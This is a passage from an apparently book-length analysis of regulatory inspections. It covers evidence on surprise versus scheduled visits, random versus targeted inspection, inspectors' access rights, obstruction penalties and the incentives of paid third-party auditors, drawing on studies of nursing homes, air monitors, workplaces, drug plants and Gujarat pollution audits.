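The 15-month limit also prevents inspectors from making a visit equally likely every week. With one inspection every 53 weeks on average, the chance each week would be 1 in 53. The chance that a home goes more than 65 weeks without an inspection would then be (52/53)^65, or about 29%, so more than a quarter of the gaps would break federal law. Under any legal maximum, a home that has not been inspected by the last permitted week knows that inspectors must come that week. An inspectorate can still return to a few homes after two or three months, so that no home can rule out an early visit. There is some evidence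 that this would help, because homes relaxed more slowly after an inspection in states where the gaps already varied more.

### Air pollution on days without a monitor

American air-quality monitoring has come close to inspection on fixed dates. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a network of monitors to decide whether each county meets the national limits on particulate matter, the tiny particles in dust and smoke. Most monitors collect particles on a filter that staff must handle and analyse. To save money, the EPA has let many sites sample only one day in six, and it publishes the calendar before the year begins. In the 1990s it estimated that a site cost about 21,000 dollars a year on this schedule and 41,000 dollars with daily sampling.

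Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily morning satellite readings to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

Pollution did not follow the six-day cycle around sites that sampled every day, or around a set of monitors that mostly kept to the same schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Zou also followed 490 sites whose monitors the authorities retired. While the monitors ran, pollution was about 2.1% lower on monitored days. The gap closed afterwards because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored, while it hardly changed on other days. This suggests that somebody had been reducing emissions on monitored days without shifting them to other days.

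The gap exceeded 7% in counties where the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, but there was no gap where pollution was far below the limit.

The limits apply to whole counties, and a county that breaks them can face stricter rules for its factories and lose federal money for roads. Zou suspected local governments of coordinating some of the reductions, since a single factory has little reason to act alone and rarely sees last month's readings. Many local agencies issue public warnings on days with bad air, urging people to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings can explain only part of the gap.

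Local agencies may also switch monitors off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

More frequent sampling seems to help. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou still found a response at some of those sites that were far from any daily monitor. Choosing sampling days at random and keeping them secret could also close the gap, without extra samples. The EPA chose a regular cycle partly because a random one is harder to administer.

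### What a visit changes afterwards

The nursing homes and counties changed their behaviour because they expected to be checked. A lottery in California let researchers measure what happens at a workplace after an inspection. From 1996 to 2006, the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 eligible firms that were not chosen. The two firms in each pair were in the same industry and region and had similar numbers of workers.

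In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) explained why the researchers did not use the injury logs that employers keep for inspectors. Inspectors often find gaps in the logs and demand fuller ones, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries even if the workplace is no more dangerous. When the federal safety agency heavily fined a few large factories for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large plants more than doubled. The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead, because an inspection gives nobody a new reason to file one.

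Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 2.1% to 17.7% for injuries and from 8.3% to 51.3% for costs. The decline seemed to last for at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections had reduced jobs, pay or sales, and 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, against 5.6% of the others.

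Five years is much longer than the roughly 20 weeks in which nursing homes relaxed. The difference may come from what inspectors ask for. A guard stays on a saw once a firm has fitted it, but a nursing home has to keep paying for extra nurses.

The California study covers firms with a single site and at least ten workers. It does not measure how much the threat of an inspection improved safety at firms that inspectors never visited, so the full effect could be larger. It also excludes inspections that follow a complaint or an accident, which make up about half of the American total.

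### Choosing whom to visit

Extra visits achieved much less in Gujarat, a state in western India. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, in which doubling inspections raised citations without lowering average emissions. According to J-PAL's project summary, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants to extra inspections and left the other 479 as they were. Each plant assigned to extra inspections was sure of a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three, which makes about three visits a year. Officials had no say in which plants in the group got the extra visits.

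Compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues attributed this to poor targeting, since the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while a plant that officials expected to be among the dirtiest might get ten. In the researchers' simulations, the inspections that officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because a random visit often goes to a plant with little to clean up.

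Officials who choose which plants to inspect can pursue a plant for good reasons, but they can also spare one for private reasons. In Gujarat, the benefits of this discretion outweighed the risk. But the regulator still knew little about how much each plant polluted, and Duflo and colleagues estimated that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

A US study tested whether statistical prediction could improve the choice of sites to inspect. Under a programme for workplaces with high injury rates, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose which eligible sites to inspect by lot. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. They then used machine learning to predict where inspections would have prevented the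 most serious injuries.

A regulator can aim for the sites with the most expected injuries or for those where a visit would prevent the most. Suppose site A is expected to have 20 injuries and a visit would prevent one of them, while site B is expected to have 10 and a visit would prevent two. The inspector should go to B, although A is more dangerous. Johnson and colleagues found that choosing the sites where visits would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many as OSHA's actual inspections did. Choosing the sites with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well, and predicting injuries is easier than predicting what a visit will change.

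The 9% figure calls for some caution. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance. Among 13,251 workplaces, those chosen by lottery for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years than the others, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). About 20% of the chosen workplaces were never inspected, and 24% of the others were inspected within three years, so the comparison understates the effect of an inspection. The true effect is probably above 3%, but whether it reaches 9% is less certain.

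### Lighter inspections for homes with good records

Since September 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US federal agency that runs Medicare, has let states use a form of risk-based targeting in which nursing homes with good records get a shorter inspection. CMS (2026) expects about 12% of homes to qualify at first. The 15-month limit still applies, so the change affects how thoroughly inspectors look but not when they come.

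PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care, summarised the rules. The shorter inspection covers all the required areas but samples fewer residents, uses fewer inspectors and takes about half the time. To qualify, a home needs the top overall rating of five stars, an inspection score in the better half of its state and an inspection within the past 18 months. Its last round of inspections must have found no actual harm, and it must not have changed owners since then. States can still carry out a full inspection if they have concerns about residents' safety. CMS marks qualifying homes with an icon on its public website.

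CMS argues that inspection resources are scarce and that time saved at good homes can go to worse ones. Congress has not raised the inspection budget since 2015, while the complaints that states must investigate have increased by more than 20%. CMS tried the shorter inspection at more than 100 homes in 22 states from 2023 and reported findings comparable to those of full inspections. LeadingAge (2026), which represents non-profit providers, called the decision "a significant win" for residents, providers and regulators.

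The Long Term Care Community Coalition (2026), which campaigns for residents, wants CMS to withdraw the policy. It argues that inspectors already miss or understate too many violations, so a good record may only reflect weak inspections. A home can also deteriorate quickly after losing its manager or cutting staff, long before its ratings change. The coalition also objects to the gold trophy icon, because families may take it as a promise of good care. It proposes that inspectors make better use of data CMS already collects, such as staffing levels and hospital admissions.

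Using a model of nursing homes, Gandhi and colleagues estimated that lasting differences between homes account for 47% of the variation in quality, so a home's good record partly predicts its later quality. But the other 53% changes over time, and an inspection result predicts little of it after half a year.

The savings also look modest. If 12% of homes take half the usual time, states save about 6% of their routine inspection hours. The states with the worst delays will probably save least. The database *Nursing Home Inspect* (Talbot, Groeger and Ornstein, 2017, updated June 2026) shows that 84% of homes in Alabama had gone two years or more without a standard inspection. None of those homes can qualify, because the rules require a standard inspection within the past 18 months.

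The pilot was too small to show whether lighter inspections miss rare but serious problems. If 1 in 100 low-risk homes had such a problem, a pilot of 100 homes would have a 37% chance of including none. Kauffman (2026), in *Ten Iowa care facilities cited for abuse have federal 'gold trophy' status*, reported on a study that found ten Iowa homes eligible for the shorter inspection despite citations for abusing residents in 2025 or 2026. That is troubling, but the number alone does not show whether eligible homes have more or fewer such citations than other homes.

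### Why some visits should be random

A risk score can go wrong without anyone noticing, because the regulator mostly learns about the sites it visits. Under the nursing-home policy, for example, a home's last inspection helps decide whether its next one will be short. A short inspection may find less, which would help the home qualify for another. The other criteria provide some protection, especially the staffing rating, which CMS bases on payroll records.

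Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 sites, scores 200 of them as high-risk and 800 as low-risk, and can make 200 visits a year. It visits every high-risk site and finds serious violations at 60 of them (30%). It believes that only 16 of the low-risk sites (2%) have serious violations. If the true number has risen to 80 (10%), more low-risk sites than high-risk sites have serious violations, but the regulator will not find out because it has no visits left for them.

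Suppose the regulator moves 50 of its visits to low-risk sites drawn by lot. It should find about one serious violation if the risk score is right, and about five if the true figure is 10%. If the score were right, it would find five or more less than 1% of the time. Even if the true figure is 10%, the regulator catches fewer violators this year, about 45 at the remaining 150 high-risk sites and 5 at the low-risk sites, instead of 60. A single year's lottery can still miss the problem by chance, so the regulator should add up the results over several years.

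Random visits also preserve some deterrence. In this example, they give a low-risk site about a 6% chance of inspection each year (50 ÷ 800). Without them, the site would have no chance of inspection, and its operator may work that out.

Targeting depends on data from past random inspections. Johnson and colleagues could estimate which workplaces would benefit most from an inspection only because OSHA had chosen workplaces at random, and Duflo and colleagues needed random inspections in Gujarat to show that officials were good at choosing where to inspect. CMS allows full inspections of homes that qualify for short ones if there are safety concerns. These homes will not be a representative sample, because concerns often begin with a complaint and some residents are too frail to make one. If states also fully inspected one in ten qualifying homes, chosen at random, CMS could compare more than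 100 full inspections a year with the short ones.

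## What inspectors may see and whom they may question

Access rights determine which places, records, systems and people inspectors may lawfully see, copy, test or question. Inspectors can use each right to find a different gap between written and actual practice. The shorter nursing-home inspection samples fewer residents than a full one. Who picks the residents also matters, because a manager who can choose will probably introduce inspectors to those who are well looked after.

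| What inspectors may do | A gap it can expose |
|---|---|
| Enter the premises | The company reports a working plant, but the building stands empty |
| Choose the rooms | The manager's tour leaves out the storeroom where staff keep expired stock |
| Read original records | The same pen and handwriting fill a month of readings that three people supposedly took |
| Take copies | Someone rewrites a record after the visit, and the copy preserves the first version |
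| Use live systems | The laboratory's computer holds failed tests that the printed report omits |
| Take samples | The log records a cleaning, but a swab from the pipe grows bacteria |
| Question staff in private | The rota lists two nurses at night, but the nurses say there is usually one |

Inspectors who choose which rooms to see can find problems that a manager would otherwise hide. Suppose a hospital has 20 fridges and four are too warm. If the manager knows which four and shows the inspector three others, the inspector finds nothing wrong. An inspector who picks three at random has a 51% chance of opening at least one warm fridge, and one who picks six has a 79% chance.

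Access to records helps only if it covers the right ones. At Upper Big Branch, inspectors could read the official book of hazards, but the company had noted some hazards only in its production records. An inspector who may ask for any record about safety, whatever its title, can compare the two. Live systems go further, because laboratory software often logs every test, including those a chemist repeated until the sample passed. (The EU AI Act similarly lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model itself, and not only to documents about it.)

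Staff can tell inspectors what happens on ordinary days when no inspector is there. American workplace safety law lets inspectors question employees privately, which matters because few people will contradict a manager sitting next to them. A private interview can still identify an employee as the source if the inspector talks to no one else and then cites a violation that only that employee could have described. Inspectors can reduce this risk by interviewing several people, including some with nothing to report.

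### Kitchens inspected by video call

A scheduled video call weakens most of these rights and also gives the site advance notice. Researchers can measure part of this effect because Maricopa County switched to video inspections in May 2020. The county told hospital and nursing-home kitchens to have a thermometer and a flashlight ready at the appointed time. The person in charge measured food temperatures, tested the cleaning solution and opened containers while the inspector watched.

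Inspectors might record fewer violations on video because staff had fixed them beforehand or because the camera missed them. To isolate the effect of notice, Makofske tracked five violations that kitchens had to rule out by testing in both video and in-person inspections. Four concerned the temperature or cooling of food, and the fifth concerned clean and sanitised surfaces. A warm fridge gives the same reading on camera as it does in person, so if inspectors found fewer of these violations on video, staff had probably corrected them before the call.

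| Violations recorded | Change from the level before video |
|---|---|
| Five tested violations, during video inspections | −53% |
| Five tested violations, at later surprise visits | back to the old level |
| All violations, during video inspections | −41% |
| All violations, at the first surprise visit afterwards | +28% |

These figures come from Makofske's April 2025 draft. In a 2024 draft, the changes in all violations were −39% and +25%. The article appeared in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* in 2025.

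Nearly all of the fall in tested violations had appeared by the first video inspection, and it vanished when surprise visits resumed. If kitchen managers had been learning from doing the tests themselves, as the county had hoped, the fall should have come after the first video inspection and lasted beyond the final one.

The study provides much less evidence about what the camera missed. In the 2024 draft, kitchens averaged 0.66 violations per visit before the switch, of which about 0.27 were tested ones. Video inspections recorded about 0.26 fewer violations in total and 0.14 fewer tested ones. The other violations therefore fell by roughly 29%, a smaller percentage drop than for the tested ones. Many of these other violations, such as damaged floors, are probably hard to fix before a call. The 29% combines repairs, violations that the camera missed and new violations, so it does not isolate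 the camera's own effect.

The rise in violations at the first surprise visit is the evidence that deterrence had weakened, since the kitchens were probably still expecting appointments. The rise was smaller for serious violations. In the 2024 draft, the increase was 14% and only weakly significant when Makofske gave minor violations a quarter of the weight of serious ones. Kitchens in the lower risk classes that had complied well before the switch hardly changed, so the county could move some visits from them to high-risk kitchens with bad records.

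Few agencies kept the records needed for such a comparison. PropertyCasualty360's *Worksite complaints increased while OSHA inspections fell* (2021) reported that OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, also inspected remotely during the pandemic but did not track which inspections were remote. The inspector general overseeing OSHA recommended that it identify its remote inspections, including past ones, and compare them with on-site ones. OSHA accepted, according to IPM Newsroom's *DOL Watchdog*.

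### Drug plants that hold the camera

The FDA also stopped most of its visits in March 2020. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report on the agency's drug inspectors, describes two kinds of remote assessment the FDA used instead. In a remote records review, a plant must send the documents the agency requests. In a remote interactive evaluation, the plant shows investigators around by live video or shares its screen. The FDA carried out nearly 600 records reviews in the 2021 fiscal year to gather information it would normally have collected on site. It carried out only nine interactive evaluations in three years.

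FDA officials said that the plant controlled the video, so they could see only what they were shown and could not tell whether anything was left out. Thick walls and machinery interfered with the Wi-Fi, and staff in the United States had to work through the night to watch plants in Asia.

The FDA also has weaker legal powers during a video tour than during a visit. It can take action against a plant that stops an investigator on site from photographing a machine, but not against one that refuses to show the same machine on video, because the law does not oblige plants to take part in video tours. The FDA asked for the power to act against such refusals in its budget requests for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

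This difference also slowed the document reviews. Some plants sent far too many records and others sent the wrong ones. A short telephone call could have prevented this, but investigators hesitated to ask for one because FDA officials believed that a live conversation would turn a compulsory review into a voluntary evaluation.

All ten current and former investigators the GAO interviewed preferred to inspect in person, except in limited cases such as a drug application from a plant with a good record. Remote assessments save travel, but officials said the assessments otherwise take about as long as an inspection.

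Records requests work better for narrow questions. After contaminated cough syrups and similar medicines were linked to more than 300 deaths abroad, mostly of young children, the FDA sent about 170 requests asking whether manufacturers were testing for the contaminant. The regulator learns something useful even if a plant has no test results or does not reply. But a plant can also send invented results. At the Indian plant whose records showed perfect sterility tests, investigators had to look for the samples to learn that most did not exist.

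Some regulators combine remote and on-site work. *A centralized hybrid model for regulatory inspection readiness* describes an inspector who reviewed the records of several radiotherapy sites about 14 days before visiting them. The review took one or two hours per site. When records were missing or unclear, the inspector emailed the site's physicist, who corrected them before the visit. This leaves more time on site for looking at equipment and talking to staff. An inspector who wants to know how a site ordinarily keeps its records should save the first version, because the records may be corrected before the visit.

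Inspectors can also control the camera themselves. In a mock factory inspection, regulators elsewhere watched through a mixed-reality headset, asked the on-site inspectors questions and reviewed documents. *Evaluation of a Pilot* reports that this was feasible, although the former FDA inspectors involved wanted more training with the headset. The trial did not test whether the remote regulators found more violations.

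### Who translates the answers

An inspector may have the right to question every worker in a plant and still depend on the plant's own interpreter. That interpreter can soften an answer, leave out part of it or warn the worker by tone of voice. Even an honest interpreter may not know the technical terms.

In documents quoted in GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022), the FDA acknowledged that it could not judge the competence of an interpreter supplied by a plant and had no independent way to verify that the translation was accurate and complete. Workers may also speak less freely in front of a colleague.

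The FDA designed a pilot to compare plants' interpreters with State Department interpreters in 34 to 119 inspections in mainland China. It planned to measure the effects on the inspections' thoroughness, speed and cost. The pilot was meant to start in May 2020, but GAO found that it had still not begun four years later because the FDA had prioritized its pilot of unannounced visits. Until someone runs such a trial, nobody can say how much information inspectors lose through interpretation. In the meantime, an inspector can record interviews and have an independent translator check a few of them.

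### Audit firms beyond the inspectors' reach

The rules on access rarely vary enough to show the effect of access. Foreign audit firms are an exception. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) must inspect every firm that audits a company listed in the United States, including firms abroad, but some governments have refused to let it in.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive. They also reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection did better audits whether or not their country had its own audit regulator.

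Governments decided whether to admit the inspectors, so a weak audit firm could not opt out on its own. But countries that refused may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits, and the comparison cannot account for every such difference.

Auditors may improve because inspectors came or because they might come. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. Their audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any improvement from the threat alone. The inspections therefore seem to have also changed how auditors worked for clients not listed in the United States.

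China kept the PCAOB out for years. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains that a law Congress passed in 2020 requires the board to determine whether a foreign authority prevents it from carrying out complete inspections. If an authority did so for three years in a row, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, would ban trading in the shares of companies that use the affected auditors. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

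In December 2022 the board announced that it had gained complete access to Chinese firms for the first time, and PCAOB (2022) credited the law with giving the board leverage. The terms of access resembled the rights in the table at the start of this section. According to TMTPost, the board chose two firms without consulting the Chinese government, read complete working papers, kept the information it needed and could interview anyone involved in the audits.

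Gensler, who then chaired the SEC, stressed that the announcement concerned access, not audit quality. Inspectors had found numerous deficiencies, as they usually did in a country's first year of inspections. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three Chinese firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. In July 2025 it revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm over its audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

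The dispute has since returned. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators in February 2026 that new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. Inspectors may not get in practice the access they have on paper, just as a company may not follow its own rules, so a regulator that depends on another government's cooperation should keep checking whether it still gets the files and interviews it was promised.

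### Loans that banks reported as sound

Banks report to their supervisor which loans borrowers are repaying normally and which have gone bad. A bank that reports a loan as bad has to set money aside for the loss, so it has a reason to keep calling the loan sound. The supervisor can check the totals from its office, but its inspectors have to read the loan files to see whether a borrower can pay.

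*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (2021), a Bank of Italy working paper by Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, compares banks that received on-site inspections with similar banks that did not. After an inspection, banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing. The researchers concluded that banks tend to understate their losses unless somebody checks. Inspected banks lent less for a time, but their new loans went to more productive firms.

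Some of the reclassified loans may have been borderline cases that inspectors judged more harshly than the bank had. Even so, the result suggests that visits revealed information that years of routine reports had not. It does not show how much of that information came from reading the files and how much from questioning the loan officers.

### Iraq and the buildings next door

Until 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked what governments had declared. Under the standard agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, a state listed its nuclear material and the places that held it. Inspectors verified the amounts, and on routine visits they went only to agreed points within the declared facilities. The agency could request special inspections elsewhere, but it did not use them to search for hidden sites.

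Iraq had such an agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a weapon. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings near the ones inspectors had been visiting.

The earlier inspections could be accurate about the declared material and still miss the programme, just as someone who checks every fridge on a manager's list will learn nothing about a fridge that is not on it.

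In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that add it to their existing agreements with the agency. These states must describe every building on a nuclear site, along with uranium mines, related research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors may go anywhere on a nuclear site to check for undeclared material and activities, and to other locations to resolve questions about a state's declarations. They may also wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles of uranium or plutonium, which can remain after equipment has been removed.

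Inspectors must normally give 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a site for another inspection, they can ask to see any other place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Two hours is enough time to lock away papers, but probably not to dismantle a plant or remove every particle from its walls.

The protocol applies only to states that agree to it, and Iran, which had been applying it provisionally, stopped in 2021. Inspectors also need some idea of where to look. In Iraq they had satellite images and information from a defector, as well as the right of entry. Wide access is much less useful to an inspectorate without tips, complaints or outside data to direct its visits.

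### Refusal, delay and broken seals

Iraq also used force to obstruct inspectors. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying enrichment equipment. In September it held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents they had found. Companies usually obstruct inspectors in less confrontational ways, such as keeping them waiting, saying they have lost the key to a cabinet or deleting messages.

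Since 2012, American law has treated a drug as adulterated if the plant that made it delays, denies or limits an inspection. The drug then cannot lawfully be sold in the United States, however pure it is. One example of obstruction in FDA guidance is a plant that leaves an investigator in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the necessary documents or staff. GAO reports that the FDA has also sent warning letters to plants that failed to answer records requests, and has put some on a list that lets border officials detain their products.

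The European Commission relies on fines to enforce its competition inspections. Its inspectors can enter business premises, seal rooms overnight, copy records and ask staff to explain documents. Obstruction can cost a company up to 1% of its yearly turnover. In 2008 the Commission fined the German energy company E.ON 38 million euros over a broken seal on a room where inspectors had stored documents. It did not have to prove that anyone had removed a document, and the EU courts upheld the fine. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances 15.9 million euros because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor.

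A fine for obstruction deters a company only if it exceeds what the company expects to save by obstructing. Suppose a company expects a cartel fine of 5% of turnover if the Commission proves its case, and deleting messages would cut the chance of proof from 60% to 20%. Deleting them would save it an average of 0.4 × 5% = 2% of turnover, twice the 1% maximum fine for obstruction. The Commission can also raise the cartel fine when a company obstructs it, which makes deleting evidence less attractive. The American rule is harsher for a plant that depends on the US market, because the plant can lose all its sales there, whatever the inspection would have found.

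Some businesses can refuse entry until inspectors get a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm had turned away an OSHA inspector, and the US Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant to enter without the owner's consent. OSHA could get one without showing that it suspected a violation, as long as it had chosen the firm under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the kind of lottery it later used. It can also get the warrant without telling the firm, which preserves some of the surprise. In 1981 the Court let mine inspectors enter without a warrant, partly because the law already specified how often they must come and which standards they enforce.

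Companies also object that inspectors could reveal trade secrets. Some have good reason to worry, since an inspector may later visit a competitor or work for one. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such secrets without authorisation. It also excludes some subjects from FDA inspections, including prices, financial data and most personnel data.

Arms control treaties protect secrets during the visit itself through measures known as managed access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state inspected at another state's request may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and remove confidential papers from offices. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms if the inspectors choose which ones. Because a cover can hide a violation as well as a secret, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has concealed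 is harmless.

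## Who inspects and who pays them

Two inspectors with the same access rights can visit the same factory and write very different reports. One may know which laboratory files to open, while the other may be tired, new to the job or hoping the factory will hire them again next year. The state pays official inspectors regardless of what they find, but governments also rely on private auditors, often paid by the company they examine, to check accounts, food, working conditions and pollution.

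### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, dissatisfied with the results of official inspections, ordered the more heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

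Hardly anybody trusted the audits. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (800 dollars), but plants paid 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, auditors were probably making up some of the readings. The regulator assumed the reports were inaccurate and barely reviewed them. The industry then went to court to end the scheme, arguing that the regulator never followed up on the audits.

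*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed these terms for 233 plants, chosen at random from all 473 that had to submit audits in two industrial regions.

| | Ordinary terms (240 plants) | New terms (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, by lot |
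| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | Yes, in the second year |

The repeat measurements were back-checks, meaning second, independent inspections of a sample of sites to test whether the first report was true. College staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spot. The auditors knew that the colleges would repeat one reading in five, but not which ones. If the checks were assigned independently, an auditor who invented readings at ten plants had about an 89% chance that at least one of them would be back-checked (1 − 0.8^10).

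Pollution changes from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little. But an honest auditor's readings should be too high about as often as too low. The researchers therefore scored auditors on their average gap:

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

For one measure of water pollution, the legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre and the standard deviation was 203. An auditor who reported 28 where the back-check found 130 would have a gap of (28 − 130) ÷ 203, or about −0.5 standard deviations. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

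### Readings just below the limit

At plants on the ordinary terms, auditors reported 73% of their readings for airborne particles as between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and only 7% as above it. Back-checks at the same plants found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

The back-checks did not show the cluster just below the limit that appeared in the auditors' reports. They would have shown it if plants had been saving money by cleaning their emissions only as much as the law required. The back-checks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, apparently because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a low one.

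Across all the pollutants, the back-checks found 56% of readings within the limit, while auditors reported about 85%. The new terms cut this 29-percentage-point gap by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Some false reporting continued, and auditors on the new terms still put 39% of their particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked on both sets of terms, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants on the new terms. This suggests that the difference did not arise only because better auditors signed up for the better pay.

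About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants audited on the new terms, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The difference was partly due to a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. By contrast, doubling official inspections in Gujarat did not lower average emissions.

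The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from plants far above it. Those plants were the most likely to be punished after an accurate report. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

The researchers put the cost of the reform at 1,300 dollars per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at 7,300 dollars, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

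### Four changes at once

The plants on the new terms got the lottery, the central fund and the back-checks together, and the bonus a year later. The sample was too small to test each change separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

These reforms probably depend on one another. If a regulator only raises the fee, an auditor can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If it only assigns auditors at random, the plant can't shop around for a lenient one, but it can still offer a bribe. If it only adds back-checks, plants will keep hiring auditors known to be lenient.

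The bonus started later, which allows a partial test of its effect. At the plants on the new terms, reported pollution had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. There was no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed that season could explain the jump.

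Back-checks may also matter by themselves. Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers back-checked some plants on the ordinary terms, where auditors had not expected it. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at these plants then reported more accurately.

A regulator that copies only the cheapest part of the package shouldn't expect the same results. It is also unclear how long the results would last, since the experiment ran for only two years and the college staff might eventually start colluding with the auditors they checked.

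### Which auditors record more

Clothing, toy and electronics brands pay private firms to check whether their suppliers use child labour, underpay workers or lock fire exits. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan that had barred windows and locked emergency exits. The factory had passed such an audit weeks earlier.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted by one large auditing firm between 2004 and 2009. It compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results. It also allowed for the year, the size of the audit team and the number of earlier audits, the last because factories usually had fewer violations at each successive audit. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

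| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| An auditor on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| Best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, possibly by chance |

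Teams with a more experienced member also recorded more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no clear difference.

The researchers could not observe why mixed and all-female teams recorded more. Auditors told them that most factory workers were women and spoke more openly to other women, while male managers sometimes found it hard to open up to a woman. A mixed team may therefore hear more from both workers and managers.

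Nobody independently checked these audits, so a longer list of violations could mean the team was more diligent or just fussier. The comparison would also be biased if the firm sent its best auditors to factories that were getting worse. The firm's managers said they assigned auditors by language and availability and made sure each team had a qualified leader.

When the factory paid, auditors recorded about 8% fewer violations, a small effect compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually couldn't switch to a more lenient audit firm.

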